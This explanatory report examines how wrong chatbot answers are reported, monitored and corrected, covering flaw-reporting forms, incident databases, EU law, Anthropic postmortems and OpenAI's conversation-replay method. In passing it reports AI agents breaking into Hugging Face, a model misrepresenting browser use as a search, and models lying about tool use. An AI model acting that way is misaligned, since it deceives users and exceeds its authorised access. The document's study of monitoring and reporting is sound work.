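The hospital pharmacist who recognized an overdose on a colleague's screen has several ways to report it. The quickest is the feedback button, which most chatbots show as a thumbs-down icon under each answer, often with a box for comments. Clicking it usually sends the provider the conversation too, so engineers can see the exact answer without reproducing it. But they can't tell from a click without a comment whether the answer was false, rude or too long, and people outside the company never see the complaint.

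There seems to be no public figure for the share of wrong answers that users report, but the share is probably small. Users can't report errors they miss, and people often keep quiet about errors they notice, as the survey of oncologists showed. Lauren McIlvenny, a security specialist quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, thinks many AI flaws have gone unreported because there was no formal way to report them.

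Some users complain on social media instead, and in April 2025 such complaints helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw an update to ChatGPT. However, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that this works best for problems that affect many users and make entertaining posts. A post about a chatbot giving the wrong dose of hydromorphone is therefore unlikely to spread widely.

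### Twelve reporting systems

A user who wants to do more than click a button can look for a reporting form. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems, belonging to AI developers, cybersecurity organizations and incident databases. Three let people report anonymously, nine have a way to make a problem public, and eight coordinate with other organizations. The shortest form, which OpenAI runs through the security company Bugcrowd, has 7 fields, and the longest, from MITRE ATLAS, a project that catalogs attacks on AI systems, has 53.

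Many of these systems are meant for security researchers. An ordinary user would probably do better with OpenAI's "Report Content" form, which accepts complaints about content that violates the company's policies or doesn't meet expectations. But it is the only one of the 12 that doesn't offer anonymity, coordination with other organizations, or a way to make the problem public.

The forms also tend to omit details that developers need. Claude, for example, comes in several models and versions, and people use it on Anthropic's website, through an API or inside other companies' products. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, the version, how the person accessed it and where the person was, but most forms have a field only for the model's name.

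Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect the competitors' systems. Models from different companies can also give the same false answer, as they did about Scrum's Product Owner, so reporting the error to one company may not help users of the others.

### One form for every kind of flaw

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an open-source system that lets people send one report to several organizations.

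- A flaw is a condition or behavior that allows an AI system to violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It is the broadest term, and covers problems that haven't harmed anyone yet.
- An incident is a real event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation.
- A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use this term.
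- A vulnerability is also a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but the term comes from software security.

Few users would know which of these terms fits their problem, so the form has two yes-or-no questions and sorts the report by the answers.

| | Someone could exploit it | Nobody could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

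Another opening question is whether the problem involves sexual images of children. If it does, the form directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because possessing or submitting the evidence may be illegal.

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several universities, about a form for reporting flaws. People who report flaws wanted the form to be short, while those who receive the reports wanted more detail. The form now has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and shows only those relevant to the case. Some experts couldn't tell whether it was for everyday users or specialists. The designers decided to serve both, and added plain-language labels and an "unknown" option for technical questions.

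At the end, the person can download the report in a format that other organizations' software can read, and choose who should receive it. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a flaw separately to a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

FLARE-AI has been online since July 1, 2026, but its makers launched it as a demo that could deliver reports to only a few organizations. One of its connections is to VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon's CERT Coordination Center uses to coordinate fixes for software flaws. McIlvenny says the center can alert all affected companies and give a flaw a CVE number, like the one for Heartbleed.

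There appears to be no public count of reports made with FLARE-AI. The system doesn't store reports centrally, which gives people control over who sees them. But if 50 people report the same false answer to different organizations, nobody may realize how many people have reported it.

### A wrong tax answer in the form

Suppose a chatbot tells a user she can make $6,000 in investment gains without paying tax. That was true two years ago, but the limit is now $3,000. She pays $600 too little, and the tax office later charges her that amount plus a $50 penalty. (These figures are invented.) She decides to report the answer through FLARE-AI.

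The opening questions are easy. The chatbot's answer has already cost her $50 and nobody could exploit the error, so her report is about a real-world incident. She names the chatbot, chooses "unknown" for the model's version, describes what happened, and marks the harm as economic.

The form also asks about potential policy violations and links to the provider's policies. A wrong tax limit may not violate any of those policies. It still counts as a flaw if "implied policy" includes the expectation that a chatbot won't misstate tax law, but then almost any false answer is a flaw, and the organizations that receive the reports would need another way to decide which ones to investigate.

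Security organizations have the most experience with coordinating repairs, but a wrong chatbot answer isn't the kind of problem they usually handle. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a group that tests AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioral flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible, be exploitable by malicious actors, and have a specific technical fix. Behavioral flaws include patterns that make a system less reliable. A tendency to give an outdated tax limit is a behavioral flaw, and a single wrong answer may not be enough to show that the tendency exists.

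When a user reports a rare error, an engineer may ask the same question five times and get five correct answers. The engineer then can't tell whether the user found a real error or misread the answer. Longpre and colleagues list an optional report field for a session identifier, which could solve this because the provider could use it to find the original conversation in its logs. Other optional fields cover steps to reproduce the problem and evidence files, but none is specifically for saved memories or search results. The user would have to know that these can affect an answer and describe them herself.

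Her report is also easy to ignore because she lost only $50. If the same answer cost 20,000 people $50 each, they lost $1 million in total, but few of them would fill out a form over $50. During the consultation, academic researchers noted that subtle misinformation may seem minor to one person but be severe at scale. FLARE-AI therefore includes separate ratings of the harm to individuals and to society. But our user doesn't know how many other people got the same answer, so her rating of the harm to society would be a guess.

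### What incident databases count

The user could also submit her case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, but most entries come from the news. Editors group reports about the same event under one incident number. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *What experts can learn tracking AI harms* (2026), the database is meant to capture "emerging risks and especially significant issues", so it may not be the right place to report a $50 tax penalty.

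On September 21, 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database showed five recent entries. Two were about police officers who had used license-plate readers to track women they knew, one was about fake sexual images, and one was about a man who had used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack. The only one about a false statement by an AI system involved Rebecca Green, an Australian patient who had agreed to let an AI scribe listen to her appointment with a urologist and write notes. The scribe incorrectly noted that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The case is in the database because she found the error and Australia's public broadcaster, ABC, reported her story.

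The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor to give policymakers evidence for decisions about AI safety. The monitor automatically collects news about AI from around the world rather than relying on people to submit cases.

Both collections can show that a type of failure has occurred and help people find similar cases. A hospital considering an AI scribe can learn from Green's case to ask patients to check their notes. But Dai and colleagues argue that adding up the entries gives, at most, a rough count of news events. Both collections are therefore biased toward published errors, and neither can show how often a particular chatbot is wrong.

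Even trends over time are hard to interpret. By September 2026, incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1,697, but some numbers may be unused, so the database may hold fewer incidents than that. One of the license-plate cases has a report dated September 16, 2026, but the report is based on a news story from October 2022. A chart based on report dates would place that case almost four years late. The number of entries can also rise because journalists take more interest in AI or editors have more time, even if AI systems cause no more harm than before.

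### Serious incidents under EU law

Companies must report some problems by law. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two such duties. Article 55 requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

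The duty for general-purpose models already applies, and a law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, says that the 2026 changes to the Act don't defer it. The duty for high-risk systems, set out in Article 73, also seems to be in force, but it is unclear whether any system legally counts as high-risk yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left Article 73's starting date at August 2, 2026, but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what they must do. Those rules will apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

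Most wrong answers would not be serious incidents in any case. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A $50 penalty is far below that threshold. Even 20,000 such penalties together probably wouldn't meet it, since each person suffered a separate small loss.

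A fatal overdose of hydromorphone could qualify, because the definition includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. The sodium bromide poisoning might also have qualified, if a chatbot's answer led to it. But a company can report only what it knows about, and even the poisoned patient's doctors never saw the conversation.

The laws are mainly designed for rare and severe events, and they have gaps even for those. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* discusses a 2026 case in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. California officials said the break-in didn't meet the threshold in the state's own reporting law.

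### How drug regulators use unconfirmed reports

Drug regulators can learn from unconfirmed reports. A patient who develops liver damage after taking a new drug usually can't prove that the drug caused it, and neither can her doctor. Regulators collect such reports anyway and look for side effects that people report unusually often for one drug.

Suppose that a regulator has 1,000 reports about a new drug, and 40 of them mention liver damage. Of 100,000 reports about other drugs, 1,000 mention it. The regulator can compare the two shares:

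(40 / 1,000) / (1,000 / 100,000) = 4.

Liver damage makes up four times as large a share of the reports for the new drug as for the others. This figure, the proportional reporting ratio, gives the regulator a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the drug is harmful. Doctors may prescribe it mostly to people who already have liver problems.

The method can work even though most people don't report side effects. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94 percent of side effects went unreported. If people report 6 percent of side effects regardless of the drug or the symptom, all the numbers in the calculation shrink by the same factor and the ratio is still 4. Uneven reporting is a bigger problem. If a news story about the new drug prompts more patients to report liver damage, the ratio will rise even if the drug is harmless.

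American health agencies monitor vaccines in a similar way through the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Dai and colleagues describe how VAERS helped explain cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Doctors had noticed individual cases, but only an analysis of many VAERS reports showed that the risk was concentrated in younger men. The researchers argue that an analysis by age and sex could have shown this sooner.

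Someone has to look for patterns in error reports after they are collected. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints about banks to the banks, which must respond. Dai and colleagues write that this system focuses on individual cases, although outside researchers have found patterns of problems by analyzing the complaints together. A chatbot provider could make the same mistake if it apologized to every user who reported a wrong tax limit but never counted the reports.

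### What would work for chatbots

A reporting system for chatbots could also accept errors that nobody has reproduced. The user who got the wrong tax limit would only need to supply the question, the answer, the product and the date. During the FLARE-AI consultation, security researchers worried that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested software to detect them. For false answers, near-identical reports would be useful evidence, so the system should group and count them rather than discard them.

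In one respect, chatbot errors would be easier to investigate than drug side effects. Finding out whether a drug causes liver damage may take a large study, but anyone can look up a tax limit on the tax office's website. If 30 people report the same limit, one check will show whether it was wrong. Checking would also help identify correct answers that people reported because they disliked them, although it wouldn't prove that the chatbot gave the reported answer.

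Under-reporting would probably be worse for chatbot errors than for drug side effects. A patient with a rash knows that something is wrong even if she doesn't know the cause, but a user who is given the wrong tax limit may not notice anything. Suppose that a chatbot answers a million tax questions and gets 1 percent of them wrong. If users notice 5 percent of those 10,000 errors and report 6 percent of the ones they notice, the company will receive 30 reports. If all 30 are about the same outdated limit, the pattern will be obvious. If the errors are spread evenly over 300 tax rules, there will be an average of one report for every ten rules, which is too few to show a pattern.

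Chatbots also change more often than drugs. A pill made in March normally has the same ingredients as one made in June, so a regulator can combine reports from both months. A chatbot's provider may have replaced the model in between, and 15 reports from before the change would be weak evidence about the new version. The provider may be the only one who knows that the model changed, or how many people asked about the tax limit in each period.

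Professionals could report some of the errors that users miss. Dai and colleagues describe a project in which doctors and other staff in a hospital system gave feedback on an AI scribe. They had been at the appointments, so they could recognize mistakes in the notes. The researchers grouped the comments and found types of error that could affect patient safety. The hospital could then tell the scribe's maker and warn its own staff. Accountants and tax officials could similarly report errors in tax answers, since they might see the same outdated limit in many people's returns. They would have to ask where each person got the figure, because it could have come from an old web page instead of a chatbot.

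It is less clear who should run such a system. A provider could check reports against its logs and fix the chatbot, but it could also keep embarrassing findings to itself. An independent organization could publish them, but it would have no access to the logs and might run out of money. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, collected reports of YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching. It found that people who didn't speak English were affected most. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its recommendations as a result. Dai and colleagues know of no public system in mainstream use that collects individual reports about an AI product, looks for patterns and acts on them.

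## What providers monitor and publish

A chatbot's provider can look for errors without waiting for someone to report them. Its servers handle every question and answer, so only the provider can check answers at scale and see which version of the product generated each one. Its access is still limited because companies restrict which employees may read conversations, and users can delete them or refuse their use in research. Some businesses that use a model through an API arrange for the provider to store nothing.

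Providers publish little of what they learn. Their closest equivalent to an erratum is a postmortem, an account of what went wrong in a service, why it happened, how long it lasted, and what the company changed. Anthropic has published two detailed postmortems about Claude.

### Three server faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (September 17, 2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

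The first fault began on August 5, when some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for an upcoming version that could read much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it far more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16 percent of requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server as the first, so the fault could affect one user's whole conversation and none of a colleague's. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message.

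The second bug began on August 25. A badly configured server sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious mistakes.

The third also dates from late August and was the strangest. Before the software draws the next token, it makes a shortlist of the likeliest ones. A fault in the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a chip, sometimes caused the likeliest token to drop off that list. In the hydromorphone example, if "per dose" drops off the list, only the overdose remains. (Anthropic reported no wrong drug doses, so this is an illustration of what such a fault could do.)

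Nicely's Pentium gave the same wrong answer every time he repeated the division. This bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on, and the same prompt could work once and fail on the next try. A workaround had also hidden the bug from December 2024 until August, when engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

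Anthropic's regular tests did not reveal the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three bugs had different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints seemed to contradict each other. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also slowed the search. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not see many of the bad answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company identified the problems only after many user reports.

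Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the log on its public status page, shows that the company opened an incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the first bug began. The company corrected the routing on September 4, undid the other faulty changes between September 2 and 12, and replaced the shortcut behind the shortlist problem with an exact calculation. It also promised more sensitive tests that would run continuously on the live service, and better tools for investigating complaints without exposing private conversations. One programmer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) was unimpressed by the plan to rely on more evaluations and pointed to an apparent lack of ordinary software tests for individual components.

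### Three product changes in 2026

The second postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), covers Claude Code and two related products. This time the problems came from deliberate changes by Anthropic, and the servers were working properly.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium. At the high setting, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. The company's tests suggested that medium would be much faster and only slightly less capable. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

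On March 26, engineers tried to speed up sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier decisions, and it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on April 10.

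The third change, on April 16, added a hidden instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, however, engineers removed the hidden instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop in performance. They withdrew the new instruction on April 20.

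Each change reached a different group of users at a different time, so the combined effect looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic began to investigate in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its employees' use of the product initially reproduced the problems. It later credited users who had sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples.

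According to rentierdigital, in *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks*, an AI director at the chip company AMD filed an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions on April 2. By then Anthropic had been investigating for weeks, and one of the three changes had not happened yet, so the blog's headline that AMD caught the problem before Anthropic did is too simple. Few people have thousands of saved sessions, but the analysis shows what an outsider can do with them.

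Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's hidden instructions, to introduce risky changes more gradually, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. It also reset the usage limits of all subscribers, whether or not the faults had affected them.

| Fault | Began | Main repair | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
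| Stray characters in answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Likeliest token missing | August 25, 2025 | September 4 to 12, depending on the model | 10 to 18 |
| Lower reasoning effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Limits on answer length | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

### Corrections without a wrong answer

Both postmortems describe fixes to the service, but neither identifies specific wrong answers that users should stop relying on. A user who queried Sonnet 4 during the worst hour of August 31 can learn that about one in six requests went to the wrong server, but not whether hers did or how often misrouted requests produced false statements.

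Anthropic could probably have told a Claude Code user whether any of their messages had been misrouted. It calculated that 30 percent of Claude Code users had a misrouted message, so it must have been able to count the users affected, which suggests that its records linked the faulty requests to accounts. Someone would still have had to check the answers to find out whether any were false.

These faults were also fairly easy to notice. Readers can see that Thai characters don't belong in an English sentence, and programmers find out quickly when their code doesn't run. A fault that made Claude misstate drug doses in fluent English would probably have drawn fewer complaints. Anthropic's account of both episodes shows how much the company depended on complaints.

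### Grading, summarizing and replaying conversations

A provider can look for errors that nobody has complained about by grading a random sample of real conversations. It removes names and account details, then gives each answer to a second model that can search the web and looks for claims that the evidence contradicts. The provider can then report the share of claims that are false, or the share of answers with at least one false claim. Outsiders also audit by sampling, but here the questions come from real users.

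Providers can also summarize what people use a chatbot for without having employees read the conversations. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. A model briefly summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions of groups large enough to hide any individual. These descriptions could show that many doctors ask about children's doses, which would help an auditor decide what to test. But the auditor couldn't tell from them whether the chatbot gave the right doses, and the minimum group size could hide questions about a rarely used drug.

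OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the most detailed published account of a third method, replaying old conversations with a new model.

1. Engineers take recent conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, and software removes identifying information.
2. They delete the old model's last reply and have the new model write another.
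3. Automated graders look for unwanted behavior in the new replies and count how often it occurs.
4. After the release, the engineers make the same count on real traffic and compare it with their prediction.

OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behavior, such as lying about the use of tools. Its predictions of how often each behavior would occur were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behavior occurred in 10 of every 100,000 messages, a typical estimate would be about 15 or 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For one model, OpenAI registered its predictions before the release, so it could not adjust them afterwards to fit the results.

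In a retrospective test, the replays also showed that one model had been using a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action to the user as a search. The engineers had not been looking for this behavior, and OpenAI writes that the method would have revealed it before release.

OpenAI says the method can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If one conversation in a million were about hydromorphone, a sample of 1.3 million would contain about one of them, and the reply would have only a 3 percent chance of giving the overdose. The provider could instead search its logs for the drug's name and replay only those conversations, but someone would first have to suspect that the chatbot makes errors about hydromorphone.

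Replaying is also designed to predict how the next model will behave. It discards the old model's reply, which is the one the doctor read.

### Error rates in system cards

Developers often release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model and its test results. OpenAI's 2026 cards include tests of factual accuracy, but their written results don't include ChatGPT's error rate in ordinary use.

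OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* card (August 2026) reports tests on three sets of prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A model with web access graded the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 percent fewer factual errors than ChatGPT's previous default model on all three sets. OpenAI warns that the error rates themselves "do not reflect production prevalence", because it chose difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) describes the same three sets and gives the same warning.

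OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026 for a newer model, has less on the subject. Its factuality test uses only conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI writes that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, and gives the numbers only in a chart.

Conversations that users have flagged for errors are useful for checking whether a new model still has a known weakness, and OpenAI separately measures whether the model repeats the error the user reported. But comparing overall accuracy on these conversations favors the new model, because they reflect the weaknesses of earlier models and users haven't yet had a chance to flag mistakes that only the new one makes. They also leave out errors that users didn't notice.

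A percentage improvement can depend on what the developer counts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on flagged conversations, the model's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers contained an error only 3 percent less often. GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer, which gave it more chances to be wrong. A user who acts on a whole answer gets the smaller improvement.

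In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2 percent, but these scores may not be the missing error rate. The benchmark appears among the alignment tests, and OpenAI also says there that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities. The two scores differ by about the same factor, so they may reflect those misstatements rather than errors about drug doses or tax limits. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the system card does not always explain OpenAI's evaluations properly.

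The latest published error rates for prompts that resemble everyday use seem to be the December 2025 figures for GPT-5.2. According to Aigazine, 0.8 percent of the model's claims were wrong, and 5.8 percent of its answers contained at least one major error. A blog post by stephenvantran (2025), *GPT‑5.2*, cites a Mashable report that put the model's average error rate at 10.9 percent and gave a lower rate when it could browse the web. The 5.8 percent may therefore apply only to answers given with web access. Both accounts are secondhand, and the model is now old.

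OpenAI estimates how often its models break some of its content rules in ordinary use. For GPT-5.5, it replayed representative conversations and estimated that about 0.056 percent of replies might violate its policy on harassment. It used the same kind of conversations to test for deception, including a category called "fabricated facts". The results suggested an increase over the previous model, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms. For example, if software deletes a user's hometown from a conversation, a reply that mentions the town may look invented.

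### The grader's own mistakes

Anyone who knows how accurate a grader is can correct the reported error rate for its mistakes. Let q be the share of answers that a grader marks as wrong, s the share of wrong answers it catches, and f the share of right answers it marks as wrong by mistake. If the true error rate is e, then

q = e × s + (1 − e) × f, which gives e = (q − f) / (s − f).

GPT-5.2's true error rate could be higher or lower than the measured 5.8 percent, depending on the grader's mistakes. If the grader caught 80 percent of the wrong answers and marked no right answers as wrong, the true rate was about 7.3 percent. If it caught 80 percent but also marked 5 percent of the right answers as wrong, the true rate was about 1.1 percent. If it caught only half of the wrong answers and marked no right answers as wrong, the true rate was 11.6 percent.

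A reader needs s and f to choose between these, but OpenAI's August 2026 account of its hallucination tests gives neither. A provider would have to measure them separately for medicine, law and each language, because a grader that searches the web may find English sources much more easily than Spanish ones.

### Changelogs and fixed versions

System cards are easy to correct because every reader sees the same document. In the change log at the start of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI noted on September 22, 2026, that it had revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health answers, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. The entry leaves out the old scores.

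Some users want similar notices for the products. One wrote about Claude Code, in a comment quoted by InfoQ (2026), "At least tell users when the system prompt has changed." (The system prompt is the hidden instructions.) Boris Cherny of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that a pop-up in Claude Code had announced the change in reasoning effort, which is a fair reply but covers only one of the three changes.

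A changelog can list only the changes a company knows it has made. On March 26, Anthropic would have written that Claude Code now cleared old reasoning after an hour of inactivity, not that a bug cleared it on every turn. Even so, the entry would have given users a date and a possible cause. Providers may object that publishing hidden instructions helps competitors or people trying to get around safeguards. They could address much of this concern by announcing, for example, that an instruction about answer length had changed, without publishing its text.

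Fixed versions, often called pinned versions, let people keep using a model they have already tested. Businesses can often request a dated version through an API, but users of a consumer chatbot usually get whatever the provider is running that day. A model's name doesn't always identify its version. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT but kept the July version in its programming and work products, so two people using "GPT-5.6 Sol" could have had different models.

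Keeping old versions available is expensive because each needs its own share of the servers. It can also keep known errors in use after the provider has fixed them in a newer version. Even when a customer pins a model version, the rest of the service can still change. For example, a hospital that had approved one version of Sonnet 4 in July 2025 could still have had its requests misrouted in August. None of the six faults in Anthropic's postmortems came from a change to a model's weights. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes this as a pattern in which users think the model has become worse, but the cause is often a change in the software around it.

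### Error rates by subject and language

A provider could also publish a separate error rate for each combination of subject and language. With 20 subjects and 10 languages, that would be 200 rates and, at 1,825 answers per rate, 365,000 answers. OpenAI analyzed 1.3 million conversations for its replays, so the number of answers should not stop a large company. But checking the grader in every combination would take much more human work.

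Providers also have legal and commercial reasons to hesitate before publishing error rates. If a company reported a 4 percent error rate for drug doses, the figure could be used in a lawsuit as proof that it knew of the danger. Newspapers might also compare that figure with a competitor's 2 percent from an easier test. A common method and an outside check would make such comparisons less misleading. The legal risk would remain unless lawmakers gave companies some protection for honest disclosure, which could also make it harder for injured users to win compensation.

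### Letting researchers see conversations

Outside researchers could check a provider's figures if they had access to its logs. The European Union's Digital Services Act offers a possible model, since it lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study certain risks. But chatbot logs are more sensitive than most public posts because they contain medical questions, quarrels and business secrets, and removing names doesn't always hide who wrote them. It would be safer to let researchers send their tests to the provider's computers and receive only the totals, though they would have to trust the provider to run the tests on complete data.

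Outsiders can study donated conversations without access to a provider's private traffic. OpenAI tested this approach by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Erdal searched for complaints. Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic. So if a behavior occurred in 10 of every 100,000 messages, an outsider might estimate about 4 or 24. Such estimates are too rough to rank two similar products, but they would show whether a behavior was common or rare.

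The result is better than one might expect, given that many of the conversations are several years old and that, as OpenAI notes, people who agreed to share their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects. But the test covered the kinds of unwanted behavior that OpenAI tracks, not factual errors in particular. Factual errors may depend more on the exact mix of questions, and a public collection may contain very few questions about opioid doses for teenagers. OpenAI writes that better public datasets could narrow the gap between what developers and outside auditors can see. The company could help build one by inviting its users to donate conversations and asking them clearly whether to share each one.

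### Finding the people who received a wrong answer

noyb's request that OpenAI notify everyone who had received the false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen raises a practical question: how would a provider find them? Hydromorphone is a somewhat easier case, because the provider knows which drug to look for. It has to find the 300 doctors who received the overdose among the 10,000 who asked.

To find errors in a chatbot's answers to doctors, the provider first needs the conversations. Some doctors will have deleted theirs, and others will have used a hospital's own product, built on the same model under an agreement that the provider stores nothing. Only the hospital could search those conversations, if it had kept a log.

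The provider then has to find the wrong answers. Searching for "hydromorphone" narrows the logs to 10,000 conversations, but "per kilogram" is correct for smaller children, so a grader has to check each answer against the patient's weight. If the grader catches 95 percent of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the correct ones, it will flag 285 of the 300 overdoses and 194 correct answers. The provider would send 479 notices, about 60 percent to the right people, and 15 doctors with a dangerous answer would not get one. A human pharmacist could remove most of the false alarms in a few days.

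The search works only because the drug's name narrows it. If the provider ran the same grader over 100 million conversations on all subjects, its 2 percent false alarm rate would produce about two million mistaken notices. Notices are therefore practical for an error pattern that someone has already described, but much less so as a general service that tells people whenever an answer was wrong.

The provider also has to know who received each answer. OpenAI removes account identifiers before it replays conversations. This protects users, but an engineer who finds that an answer recommended an overdose can't tell whom to warn. To warn users, the provider would have to keep a separate key that links conversations to accounts, with strict rules on who may use it and when. Some users will dislike any message that shows the company has searched their medical questions, so a provider could ask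 in advance whether they want safety notices.

The notice should quote the wrong sentence, give its date, state the correct dose with a source, and say what to do if a patient has already received the drug. If it warned only that "some answers about medication may have been inaccurate," the doctor would have to search her chat history for the error.

The provider's lawyers may advise against sending any notices, since each one means admitting an error to someone who could sue. But a company that found 285 overdoses in its logs and warned nobody would be in a worse position if a patient died. The law could settle this by requiring notices for errors above some level of danger, so that people don't get a message about every wrong date or misspelled name.

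Computing power is a smaller obstacle for a search this narrow. OpenAI already monitors all use of GPT-6 Astra with tools outside the company, looking for actions the user has not authorized, and says that this takes significant computing power. Checking 10,000 answers about one drug would take very little by comparison.

Fixing faults quickly may be harder. The faults in Anthropic's postmortems lasted between 4 and 34 days, even though thousands of people were complaining about some of them. A doctor who looks up a dose of hydromorphone usually gives it the same day, so a fix that takes days would usually come too late for that patient.
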